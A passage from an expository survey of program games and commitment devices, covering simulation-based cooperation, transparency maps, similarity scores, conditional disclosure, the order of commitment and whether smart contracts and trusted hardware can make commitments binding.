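5. This contradicts the choice of t as the largest such number.

Each pirate's program would have to simulate more deeply than the other's, which is impossible. No stopping rule can avoid this, and neither can taking more samples.

In some games, however, it may help if programs have different rules for stopping. Cooper and colleagues describe a government that can remain democratic or become a dictatorship, and 99 citizens who can pay or evade taxes. Suppose that, as usual, each program continues to another level with a fixed probability. The government's program must have a higher probability of continuing than the citizens' programs to deter them from evading taxes, but at least one citizen's program must have a higher probability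 than the government's to deter it from becoming a dictatorship. These requirements conflict. With other stopping rules, the theorem doesn't rule out cooperation, for example if the government's program runs no simulations 80% of the time and each citizen's program has a depth of exactly one 99% of the time.

### Seeing probabilities instead of sampled moves

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, also use shared randomness to stop the simulations together and to select the agreed moves. Each program simulates the others, plays its agreed move if they play theirs, and otherwise punishes the deviator. The programs can also reveal private information to one another under the same kind of condition.

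According to Cooper and colleagues, these programs need only one earlier round and two possible responses because they can read one another's probabilities. The improved ε-grounded programs can access only sampled moves, so they use a full history.

In the pirates' game, if pirates 2 and 3 could read that pirate 1 would defect with probability 3/4, both could hire lawyers almost every time, and pirate 1 would get about 9. With sampled moves, they each miss the deviation at least a quarter of the time. But in matching pennies, reading the probabilities doesn't help the punisher. A player who tosses a fair coin still expects 1, because the opponent learns the probability of heads but not the result.

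Simulation can also be less useful to both sides when it reveals only the probabilities. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that this kind of simulation no longer always improves the outcome for both players in the type of trust game it studies. It can still raise the players' combined payoff in some games, for example if the simulating player can choose how much to trust the other.

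DiGiovanni and Clifton prove only an approximate equilibrium. Their programs sometimes cooperate without checking, so a player can gain from deviating, but by no more than

u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

where u is the highest payoff in the game. With a highest payoff of 14, as in the pirates' game, and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 0.28. The folk theorem of Cooper and colleagues gives exact equilibria.

### Where shared numbers could come from

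Filan finds private randomness more realistic than a shared random sequence. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that players without a trusted third party could use the same natural source of randomness. Players could also generate the numbers themselves with the exclusive-or method. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player write a random seed into their program. The programs would then combine the seeds and generate a long pseudorandom sequence from the result. As with single bits, no player could bias the combined seed as long as another player chose theirs fairly.

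These programs would have to read the seeds in one another's texts, so they would no longer rely on simulation alone, and the impossibility theorem wouldn't apply to them. But a finite seed can produce only finitely many sequences, so there is a largest possible T. A program that detected this value could safely defect, because the value would show that the program was not being simulated. Cooper and colleagues expect this to be hard to exploit when the seeds are long, because a player would have to compute an enormous number of sequences, but they leave the details to future work.

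### What remains unproved

No one yet knows exactly which payoffs simulationist programs can sustain without shared randomness. The impossibility theorem gives a necessary condition for such an equilibrium, but the condition may not be sufficient.

For two players, the condition allows many cooperative outcomes. It allows every outcome that gives both players strictly more than their minimax values and is efficient in the sense that any other pair of strategies would leave at least one player worse off. Nobody has shown that simulationist programs can sustain all of these outcomes.

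Cooper and colleagues sketch a more general program. It would give each player a separate rule for choosing T, and it would take several independent samples of each opponent's move in the early rounds but only one in later rounds. It would also check whether an opponent's apparent defection was a justified punishment of someone else. They conjecture, but do not prove, which equilibria this program could support, and they don't know how far even those equilibria fall short of the limit set by their theorem.

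## What each program can see of the others

The standard definition of a program game gives every program the exact text of the others. Critch and colleagues defend this assumption by comparing it with what ordinary game theory already requires. In a Nash equilibrium of a game played once, each player has to guess the others' strategies correctly, which usually takes some communication or past observation. Critch and colleagues argue that players who can come to know each other this well might often be able to show each other their source code too.

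Predicting an opponent's move requires less information than reading its program. Two drivers can each expect the other to keep to the right without knowing how the other would react to anything else. In a program game, a program must also detect when the opponent has submitted a different program from the one expected, because otherwise its threat to punish deviations would not deter them.

There are practical objections too. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, notes that full transparency is rare and is awkward for neural networks, because at least one network would have to take in another as large as itself. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that players may implement their commitments in incompatible ways. Players may also have secrets unrelated to the game. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* gives the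 example of a bank account password, which you shouldn't have to reveal to convince someone that you won't betray them.

### Transparency maps

Duclaux and colleagues replace the opponent's text with a belief, which is a probability distribution over the permitted programs. A transparency map fixes which belief each program produces. Write τ₁(P₂) for the belief that player 1's program receives when player 2 submits P₂, and τ₂(P₁) for the reverse. The programs then play

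P₁(τ₁(P₂)) and P₂(τ₂(P₁)).

If the belief always puts probability 1 on the program that the opponent submitted, the game is the standard program game. If the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, a program can't respond to the opponent's program, so choosing a program amounts to choosing a move in the base game.

Many maps lie between these extremes, and some reveal a lot without helping anyone cooperate. Suppose a program is given only the name of the programming language its opponent is written in. A player can write a defector in any language, so this information can't be used to predict the opponent's move.

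Duclaux and colleagues capture this with the idea of an undetectable deviation. Player 1 has undetectable deviations if, for every program P that player 1 might submit, every belief μ that player 1's program might receive, and every action a, there is a permitted program R such that

- τ₂(R) = τ₂(P), so player 2's program cannot tell R from P, and
- R(μ) = a.

If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure equilibria, in which each player submits a single program, are exactly the base game's pure Nash equilibria. The proof is short:

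1. Take an equilibrium (P₁, P₂) in which the programs play a₁ and a₂, and let b be any other action of player 1.
2. By the definition, player 1 could submit a program R that looks like P₁ to player 2's program but plays b on the belief it receives about P₂.
3. P₂ receives the same input as before and still plays a₂, so player 1 would get u₁(b, a₂).
4. Since player 1 cannot gain by switching, u₁(b, a₂) is at most u₁(a₁, a₂). The same argument applies to player 2, so (a₁, a₂) is a Nash equilibrium of the base game.
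5. Conversely, constant programs sustain every pure Nash equilibrium of the base game, just as they do when programs see exact texts.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation in a pure equilibrium requires visibility in both directions. If one player can deviate undetected, then by steps 1 to 4 that player must defect in any pure equilibrium. The other player can always secure 1 by submitting a program that defects, and against a player who defects, the only way to get 1 is to defect, so the other player defects too.

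The theorem also explains why tests of behavior fail if a program can tell them from the actual game. The program's player can then change the program's move in the game without affecting any test result.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

The theorem does not cover signals that are informative but imprecise. Duclaux and colleagues studied this case with the eight programs from the section on programming languages, including DupocBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate.

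Each program is adapted to take as input a belief about which program it faces. It applies its original rule to every program in the belief, as if it were certain of facing that one. It then adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least α, the *caution* level.

The beliefs come from a measure of distance between programs. When a player submits a program, the belief gives each program at distance d from it a probability proportional to e^(−d/T), so the closest programs get the most weight, and lowering T gives them even more. With *behavioral* signals, d is how many of the eight opponents the two programs act differently against. With *syntactic* signals, d is the number of edits that turn one program's code structure into the other's, divided by the size of the larger structure.

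With behavioral signals and T = 1, if a player submits DupocBot, the belief puts 67% on DupocBot, 9% each on TitForTatBot, OBot and CupodBot, 3% on DefectBot and about 2% on the rest. DupocBot would cooperate with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and a copy of itself, which together have a probability of 77%. Two DupocBots therefore cooperate at a caution level of 0.7 and defect at 0.8.

To compare the two kinds of signal, Duclaux and colleagues define the transparency level as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that one random draw from the belief would remove on average. They tested 101 transparency levels from 0 to 1 and nine caution levels. For each combination, they computed all equilibria and simulated populations that started with random shares of the eight programs. In these simulations, a program's share grows when it earns more than average.

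The table shows the lowest transparency level with a fully cooperative equilibrium.

| Caution | Behavioral signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioral signals and a caution level of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at transparency 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium also exists at 0.48. Above the threshold, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but every simulated population reaches full cooperation. Below it, populations settle on mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioral signals where they cycle and both players cooperate about 20% of the time. At a caution level of 1, programs must be certain before they cooperate, so only full transparency allows cooperation.

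The formulas and outcomes that Duclaux and colleagues give imply that the cooperation that starts at a transparency of 0.48 is between two TitForTatBots. Two DupocBots still defect at that level, because the programs they would cooperate with have a combined probability of only about 73%. Partial transparency can protect a program that would be exploited under full transparency. OBot exploits TitForTatBot under full transparency, but at 0.48 the belief about OBot puts about a quarter of the probability on DefectBot, so TitForTatBot defects against it. The remaining threat to TitForTatBot is DupocBot, which stops defecting against it between 0.47 and 0.48, when the programs DupocBot would cooperate with reach 80% of the belief.

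The thresholds also depend on how the programs use their beliefs. A program receives the whole distribution rather than a single draw from it, and at any transparency level above 0 the eight programs produce eight different distributions. One could therefore write a program that cooperates only when its belief is exactly the one a copy of itself would produce. This program would be a version of CliqueBot, and two copies of it would form a cooperative equilibrium at any level above 0. The experiment therefore shows only how much transparency these eight programs need when they add up probabilities.

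The results above assume that the proofs DupocBot would need to cooperate with DBot and EBot don't fit within its length limit. If they do fit, cooperation still wins at high transparency, but there is no single threshold. At the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear at some low transparency levels, with gaps in between. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether better information can ever remove an equilibrium outcome in general.

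### A single similarity score

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, a program receives only one number, which indicates how different the two programs are. The score may contain random noise.

In the main example, each player chooses a threshold θ, and the player's program cooperates if its score is at most θ. Each program's score is |θ₁ − θ₂| plus a separately drawn random number between 0 and 1. If both players choose a threshold of 1, neither score exceeds 1, so both programs cooperate.

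Suppose player 1 lowers the threshold to 1 − h to defect more often. This also makes the programs less similar, so both scores rise by h. For h up to 1/2, player 1 cooperates with probability 1 − 2h and player 2 with probability 1 − h. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, player 1 then expects

2h + 3(1 − h) = 3 − h,

which is less than 3. Lowering the threshold further makes things worse, and so does raising it above 1.

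Any other common threshold θ between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, in which each player cooperates with probability θ and has an expected payoff of 1 + 2θ. A common threshold above 1 is not an equilibrium. If both players choose 1.5, for example, player 1 gains by switching to 1. Player 1 then defects half the time, while player 2 still always cooperates because player 2's score is at most 1.5.

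The shape of the noise also affects how often programs can cooperate in equilibrium. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2 instead of 3, and exploiting a cooperator gives 3 instead of 4. If the noise follows a bell curve, the players must choose the same threshold in equilibrium, and it can't be above the peak of the curve. Two identical programs then cooperate at most half the time.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also proves a folk theorem. For any pair of independent strategies that gives both players at least their minimax values, some score makes that pair an equilibrium outcome, even if the score can only be 0 or 1. In the proof, the score is 0 if both players submit the agreed programs and 1 otherwise, and the agreed programs punish when they receive a 1. This in effect moves CliqueBot's comparison from the program into the score. With a constant score, the only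 equilibria are those of the base game.

More natural scores rule out unequal outcomes. The paper assumes a symmetric game with additively separable payoffs, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a score with three properties:

- It treats the two players alike.
- No program looks more similar to a given program than its own copy does.
- A player can look as different as possible while playing any strategy they like.

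Under these conditions, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other. The idea of the proof is that a player who gets less than the other could do better by submitting a copy of the other's program. This rules out, for example, such an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time, which is possible when programs can read each other's exact text.

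The paper also tested whether neural networks can learn to cooperate in this way, in a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual defection pays −5 and mutual cooperation −1. Two networks that took turns adapting to each other from a random start generally ended in defection. When each had first practiced against copies of itself and random opponents, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

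### One player who can pay to simulate the other

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* lets only one player learn about the other. That player can give up some payoff to learn the other's actual move, including the result of any random choice, and then plays a best reply to it. This does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is the best reply to either move.

It does help when the only obstacle is that one player can't trust the other. In the trust game with Alice and Bobble, Alice can invest $100,000 through Bobble's AI. If the AI cooperates, each side gains $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses her savings and Bobble gains $150,000. Simulating the AI costs $7,000. In the equilibrium where the AI defects 7% of the time, Alice simulates it five times out of six. Alice expects

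0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250,

and she would expect the same from always trusting blindly. Bobble expects $25,000 whether its AI cooperates or defects.

If simulation gets cheaper, Bobble defects less often. At a price of $1,000, it defects only 1% of the time. Alice still simulates five times out of six, because that rate makes Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

The paper proves a general version of this result. Suppose both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the base game if the simulated player could publicly commit to a move in advance. Then, except in games with certain ties in the payoffs, allowing simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any in the base game, as long as simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

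Simulation can also destroy good equilibria. Suppose two people start a business that earns each of them 100, and one of them protects their share with a four-letter password. A random guess would almost certainly fail and lead to jail, so the other person doesn't try. But if the other person can easily simulate the choice of password, they will steal the money. The first person expects this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

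Even free and optional simulation can hurt the player who has it, as in this game, where player 1 can simulate player 2:

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1: D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, player 2 always does better with L, so player 1 chooses D. With simulation, there is a second equilibrium in which player 2 chooses R, knowing that player 1 will see this and reply with U. This raises player 2's payoff from 1 to 2 and lowers player 1's from 2 to 1.

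If both players' moves in an equilibrium of the base game are certain, simulation reveals nothing new, so the equilibrium remains one when simulation is allowed, even if simulating deducts nothing from the simulator's payoff. If the simulated player randomizes, the equilibrium remains one only if the deduction is at least as large as the payoff gained from knowing the move. In matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, that gain is 1/2.

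All of this assumes that the simulated program is the one that will play, but the other player might supply fake code or change the program afterwards.

### A joint simulation that both players watch

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* gives both players access to a device that simulates their whole interaction. Before they move, the players see what their simulated copies did, but not each other's code.

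A single simulation does not make cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the simulated copies have no simulation device of their own, a player who sees a simulation knows they are in the actual game. Their move can no longer influence the opponent, so they defect.

The device therefore has to give the simulated copies a device too. At each level, it runs another simulation with probability p and otherwise makes the players move immediately. Players see the results of all simulations nested below them. A player who has seen three simulations can't tell whether they are in the actual game or in a fourth simulation that someone else is watching.

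Suppose both players cooperate unless they have seen the opponent defect, and defect otherwise. However many simulations a player has seen, the probability that they are in the actual game is 1 − p. Defecting there gains 1. With probability p they are in a simulation, and defecting would lead to mutual defection in the actual game, which costs 2. So defecting does not pay if

1 − p ≤ 2p,

which means p is at least 1/3.

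The paper proves that every combination of strategies yields the same expected payoffs as in a repeated game that continues after each round with probability p. As with ε-grounded FairBots, the deepest simulation corresponds to the first round. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore applies for any number of players, so any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minimax value arise in equilibrium if p is high enough. Some of these equilibria are unfair, such as one where a player must accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10.

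A fixed limit on the number of simulations prevents cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the device never runs more than three simulations, players who have seen three know that they are in the actual game, so they defect. Players who have seen two then know that their moves won't affect play at the next level, so they defect as well, and so on down to the deepest simulation. In some other games, a limited number of simulations can still support better outcomes, just as a limited number of rounds can in a repeated game.

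The device also requires simulations that look exactly like the actual game. This is easy if two donors each give a trusted third party a program that reads the amounts from earlier simulations and outputs a donation. It is much harder if the programs have to log in to their owners' bank accounts, because the third party would have to build a convincing copy of the bank's website.

### Private information

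Even players with fully visible programs may know things about the game that the others don't. Suppose a seller's cost is either $40 or $80 and a buyer values the item at either $60 or $100. They should trade unless the cost is $80 and the value is $60. But a buyer who admits to a value of $100 invites a higher price, so the buyer may claim a value of $60, and a worthwhile trade can fail.

DiGiovanni and Clifton let players make disclosure conditional. In this example, the buyer's program could reveal the value only if the seller's program reveals the cost and agrees to a price halfway between the two. A buyer with a value of $100 and a seller with a cost of $80 would then trade at $90. If the seller's program would use the value to charge more, the buyer's program reveals nothing. This works only if programs cannot disclose false values.

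DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such commitments and give conditions under which the outcome is *ex post* efficient. This means that even if everyone's information were public, no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. The players can reach this outcome without a mediator.

The programs that carry out these commitments are those from the previous section, so they form only an approximate equilibrium. Conditional disclosure adds efficient outcomes without removing the old ones. If both players submit programs that reveal nothing and ignore each other, neither can gain by offering to disclose, and the worthwhile trade can still fail.

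## What submitting a program commits a player to

The word "submit" covers four assumptions: somebody carries out the program's output as the player's move, the text that other programs read is the text that runs, no player can change a program after seeing the others, and all players submit at the same time. A game can drop any one of these and keep the rest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, dropping some destroys cooperation, while dropping others only changes who benefits from it.

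### Overruling the output

As the first section showed, cooperation between two CliqueBots breaks down if both players can overrule the output and take 4 instead of 3. It also breaks down if only player 1 can do this. Player 1 will defect whatever the programs return, so player 2 does best to submit a program that defects.

The binding need not be perfect, however. Suppose player 1's attempt to overrule CliqueBot succeeds with probability r and otherwise has no effect. If both players submit CliqueBot, player 1's expected payoff is 3 + r and player 2's is 3 − 3r. Player 2 loses from this, but any other program would make player 1's CliqueBot defect and leave player 2 with at most 1. The two CliqueBots therefore remain an equilibrium as long as r is at most 2/3.

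A penalty can also replace perfect binding. A player who overrules CliqueBot gains 1, so a fine of more than 1 deters this if the player is always caught. If the player is caught only half the time, the fine has to be more than 2.

### Running a different program from the one shown

Player 1 could also show CliqueBot's text but run a program that always defects. Player 2's CliqueBot would find a match and cooperate, and player 1 would get 4. If both players can do this, they have what Duclaux and colleagues call undetectable deviations, so mutual defection is the only outcome of a pure equilibrium.

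One obstacle to program equilibrium, according to Schlegel and Sun's *Conditional Recall* (2025), is that a player may modify code after the others have inspected it. They describe a partial remedy, the trusted execution environment, which is hardware that isolates a running program even from the computer's owner. Through *remote attestation*, the hardware gives outsiders a cryptographic proof of which code it is running. On recent Nvidia chips, running a language model in a trusted execution environment slows it by no more than 7%. But researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by measuring its timing and memory use, and a player who obtained the key that signs the proofs could forge them. Attestation also shows only which program ran, so it doesn't stop a player from ignoring the output.

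A program's owner can instead supply a mathematical proof that the computation followed the published code. This requires no special hardware but is slow. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) put the overhead at 10 to 20 times the normal running time for a network the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

### Submitting second

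Changing a program late does less harm if the programs read the final texts. Suppose player 2 has submitted CliqueBot and player 1 can rewrite their own program until the moment the programs run. Any text other than CliqueBot's makes player 2's program defect, so player 1 has no reason to switch from CliqueBot to another program.

A player who can rewrite their program last in effect submits second, which makes the other player a leader. Heinrich von Stackelberg studied this situation in 1934 for two firms, one of which sets its strategy first. How much the leader gains depends on what the leader can commit to. The table shows the best player 1 can do in the Prisoner's Dilemma by committing first.

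| What player 1 commits to | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| a fixed move | 1 | 1 |
| a fixed move and a payment | 3 | 1 |
| a program that reads player 2's, with no randomness | 3 | 3 |
| a program that reads player 2's and can randomize | almost 3 2/3 | just over 1 |

Player 1 achieves nothing by committing to a fixed move, because player 2 defects in reply to either one. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies the kind of commitment used in the second row. Player 1 commits to defecting and promises to pay player 2 an amount worth 1 for cooperating. Player 2 then gets 1 either way and, by the paper's assumption, breaks the tie in player 1's favor by cooperating. A slightly larger payment would make the assumption unnecessary.

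In the last row, player 1 uses its program to make an offer. The program cooperates with probability p if player 2 submits a particular text that cooperates with probability q, and defects against every other text. Player 2 gets (1 − q) + 3p by accepting and at most 1 by refusing, so player 2 accepts if p is greater than q/3. Player 1 gets (1 − p) + 3q, which is highest when q is 1 and p is barely above 1/3. By the same method, player 1 can force any feasible payoffs that give player 2 more than 1. If programs cannot randomize, mutual cooperation is the best of these for player 1.

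Only the leader's program has to read the other one, since player 2 can accept by submitting a constant program. Metagames, which Nigel Howard introduced in 1971, are one-sided in the same way. As *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) explains, only one player at a time in a metagame can respond to the other's action, while the other player has to choose a fixed action.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, connect these cases to smart contracts, which are publicly readable programs on a shared ledger that act on a player's behalf. They prove that a game with one contract is equivalent to a Stackelberg game. When each of two players has a contract, the leader can also commit to a response to every choice the follower might make.

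Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach argue that deploying a contract first never hurts a player, because the player can deploy an empty contract that leaves every move open. A program game doesn't allow this, because every program must return a move. Committing first to one visible move can therefore hurt the player, as in matching pennies. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy avoids this harm and always does at least as well as in their favorite Nash equilibrium of the base game.

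### Threats that hurt the player who makes them

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, CliqueBot's threat to defect would be credible even if it were not binding, because a player wants to defect anyway. Only the promise to cooperate has to be binding, whereas in other games the threat does. Thomas Schelling wrote in 1956 that a bargainer in this position "must commit himself to a conditional choice".

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, give a simple example. Player 2 has a coin and can keep it or hand it to player 1. Player 1 sees what player 2 has done and can then destroy them both. Suppose that destruction is worth −10 to each:

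| | Player 2 keeps the coin | Player 2 hands it over |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 does nothing** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Player 1 destroys both** | −10, −10 | −10, −10 |

Without commitment, player 1 does nothing whether or not player 2 hands over the coin, so player 2 keeps it. If player 1 submits a program that destroys both players when player 2 keeps the coin, player 2 gets 0 for handing it over and −10 for keeping it, and so hands it over. If player 1 could overrule the program, player 2 would keep the coin, knowing that player 1 prefers 0 to −10.

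When two players take turns and the follower must choose between two branches, the leader can force an outcome in one branch if the leader can also bring about something worse for the follower in the other. Here, player 1 can force any outcome except destruction. Player 1 could even make player 2 keep the coin by threatening to destroy them both if player 2 hands it over.

The threat lowers player 1's payoff only if the program carries it out, but a binding program can do so by mistake. If a fault triggers the threat with probability m after player 2 has complied, player 1's expected payoff is (1 − m) − 10m, or 1 − 11m, so the threat is worth making only if m is below 1/11. An emergency override would prevent the accident, but it would also make the threat not credible.

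The order of commitment decides who gets the coin. If player 2 has already submitted a program that keeps the coin whatever player 1 submits, the threat can only hurt player 1. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with the letters in which each new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose an enemy can read the letter and has already ordered its forces to attack if the letter calls for retaliation. The prime minister must then either forbid retaliation, which leaves the country exposed, or order it and bring on the attack.

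Landis and Schwartzbach call a game *Stackelberg resilient* if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when the players can commit one after another, in any order. They use subgame perfect equilibria, in which each player's move is the best one available at the point where they make it. The Prisoner's Dilemma is resilient to one player's commitment but not to two, because the second makes mutual cooperation possible. This is consistent with their theorem that a game resilient to commitments by some number of players is also resilient to commitments by fewer.

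They also compare two escrow schemes for online sales that serve the same purpose. One is resilient, but in the other the seller can deploy a contract that forces the buyer to dispute delivery of an item that arrived, so the buyer loses a deposit. Testing for such weaknesses is efficient when two players take turns and see every move, but it is computationally intractable in general.

### Commitments that a player may decline

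A program game forces every player to commit. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010), the published version of the 2007 paper on voluntary commitments, drops this requirement. Each player chooses a *commitment device*, which may be a program, a contract or an agent with instructions. The two devices together determine both players' moves. Like the contracts of Peters and Szentes, a device responds to the other player's device, not to that player's eventual move.

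The arrangement is *voluntary* if each player also has a neutral device for every move in the base game. A neutral device has to meet two conditions:

- It makes its move whatever device the other player has chosen.
- The other player's device responds in the same way to all neutral devices.

Under the second condition, the other device can detect that a player has declined to commit but not which move the player makes, whereas the text of a constant program reveals its move.

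The 2007 version illustrates this with a divorce that has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, hire a tough lawyer or do without one. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and defects against everyone else, while a tough lawyer always defects. With the payoffs used so far and no legal fees, player 1 gets:

| Player 1's choice | Against a flexible lawyer | Against a tough lawyer | Against a spouse who cooperates without a lawyer | Against a spouse who defects without a lawyer |
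|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Tough lawyer | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| No lawyer, cooperate | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| No lawyer, defect | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The flexible lawyer is at least as good as every other choice in each column and better in the first, so each spouse can hire one without guessing what the other will do.

By the main theorem, every two-player game has a single set of voluntary devices that can support all feasible and individually rational payoffs, including those that require correlated moves. Letting players decline does not shrink this range, because when a player declines, the other's fallback move holds that player to their minimax value. The devices also depend only on the available moves, so someone who doesn't know the players' payoffs could set them up.

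Players commit voluntarily, but once they commit, they are bound. A spouse who could dismiss the flexible lawyer at the last moment and defect would get 4, and cooperation would break down as it does between CliqueBots. A player who declines to commit may also do worse than if nobody could commit. In the coin game, player 2's minimax value is −10, so player 2 can end up handing over the coin in equilibrium, despite being able to keep it if there were no commitment devices.

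### Who carries out the moves

Tennenholtz remarks that the computer that runs the programs may determine which moves the players have selected without executing those moves. In his opening example, two programmers each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. If the computer that runs their programs also controls the disks, it can open them itself. If it only outputs "cooperate", each programmer still has to open their own disk, even though each would prefer to keep it closed.

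The proof works in both cases because Tennenholtz assumes that somebody executes the selected moves. The remark therefore separates computing a move from enforcing it, and a program's text can guarantee only the computation.

### Weaker commitments

Some protocols don't require all of these assumptions. The one in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* doesn't require anyone to read source code. Each player announces a move, sees the other's announcement, and then accepts or rejects the joint plan. The plan binds the players only if everyone accepts, and otherwise they choose freely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players proposing cooperation and accepting is an equilibrium. A player who rejects the plan, or who proposes defection and so makes the other reject it, gets a payoff of 1.

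This device enforces promises but not threats. In the coin game, player 2 can reject any plan that involves handing over the coin. Player 1 is then free to choose and does nothing, so player 2 keeps the coin. Players who accept only plans that improve on free play can't get less than free play would give them, even if their minimax value is lower.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises whose breach anyone can detect by observing the game. Courts or the fear of a bad reputation can enforce these promises without anyone inspecting how the players make decisions. The paper looks for *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off, however they would have played the original game.

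In its main example, two countries dispute a seaway, and each either sends its navy or makes an announcement. If both make announcements, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they go to war and each gets −10. The countries agree to write down their choices instead of carrying them out, and to settle the dispute by a lottery that depends on what they wrote. The lotteries turn each payoff v into 0.6v + 2, so 0 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3.2, 5 stays 5 and −10 becomes −4. (The paper prints −5.5 for war, but its formula gives −4.) If the countries play games with the same structure in the same way, they will write down what they would otherwise have done, and neither can do worse under the agreement. They need to be bound only to the lottery's result, which everyone can check.

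When such lotteries are available, an efficient algorithm can decide whether a safe improvement exists. If players can only promise not to use certain moves, deciding this is NP-complete. A third kind of commitment requires players to credibly reveal what they would have done and agree on what to do instead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they could agree to cooperate whenever both would have defected.

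Programs can include a similar rule. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), each program computes the outcome of everyone's default programs. If all the programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, they play the improvement instead. In the coin game, this could prevent destruction when player 1 has committed to the threat and player 2 to keeping the coin. But if player 2 got more than 0 by keeping the coin, the threat would no longer work.

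### Whether binding is realistic

Programs seem well suited to commitment because they follow their instructions even when their owner would prefer something else. Software agents, such as the proxies that bid for users on eBay, inspired Tennenholtz's model. A smart contract, once deployed, runs without its creator's control. Duclaux and colleagues extend the idea to model weights, company bylaws and constitutions. These bind less firmly, since developers can retrain a model and legislatures can amend a constitution.

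The objection is that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a dilemma only because the players can't make enforceable promises, so a model that enforces their programs assumes the problem away. *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* (2013) supports part of this objection, since it finds that a folk theorem no longer holds without repetition or commitment. But *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that a conditional commitment solves the Prisoner's Dilemma and an unconditional one does not, so enforcement alone is not enough. Program games show that players can choose conditional commitments separately, without a joint contract, but they don't explain where the enforcement comes from.

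Even a smart contract is binding only as long as the people running its network are willing to leave its results in place. In June 2016, an attacker withdrew more than four million units of the currency ether, then worth about $60 million, from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a contract on the Ethereum blockchain. The code allowed the withdrawal, although its designers had not intended it. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) recounts that Ethereum then changed its software to undo the damage, and the network split in two.

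Sun and colleagues report that most deployed systems watch for breaches of a commitment and penalize them, rather than proving that the commitment will hold. This works only if the penalty exceeds what a player can gain from a breach. That gain is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can be very large in finance, where one exploit of a gain that exceeded the penalty caused a loss of $20 million.

Simultaneous submission is also hard to guarantee. On a blockchain, the operators who put users' orders in sequence can see them first and place their own just before or after. Sun and colleagues expect AI agents to compete to lead too, for example by flooding a network so that rivals' commitments don't arrive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with randomized programs, a player gains almost 2 2/3 by leading instead of following. Players could publish their programs in encrypted form and reveal them once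 everyone has submitted, but the rules would then have to penalize players who refuse to reveal them.

Without binding commitments, cooperation requires some other strong assumption. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, assumes that players predict one another correctly and would have done so even if they had chosen differently. A player who considers defecting must therefore expect the other to defect as well, so both cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This equilibrium is unique when it exists, but some games have none.

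## Choosing among the many equilibria

Nash equilibrium predicts very little in a program game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it allows mutual defection, mutual cooperation and every other feasible outcome that gives each player at least 1. Different programs can also support the same outcome. Adding a comment to CliqueBot's text makes a new version of CliqueBot, and two copies of the new version are an equilibrium too.

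Players who both aim for mutual cooperation may therefore fail to reach it. If player 1 submits CliqueBot and player 2 submits a version with one extra character, the texts differ and both programs defect. Each player gets 1, although either could have had 3 by submitting the other's version. If each player picks one of n versions at random, the programs match with probability 1/n and each player's expected payoff is 1 + 2/n, or 1.2 with ten versions.

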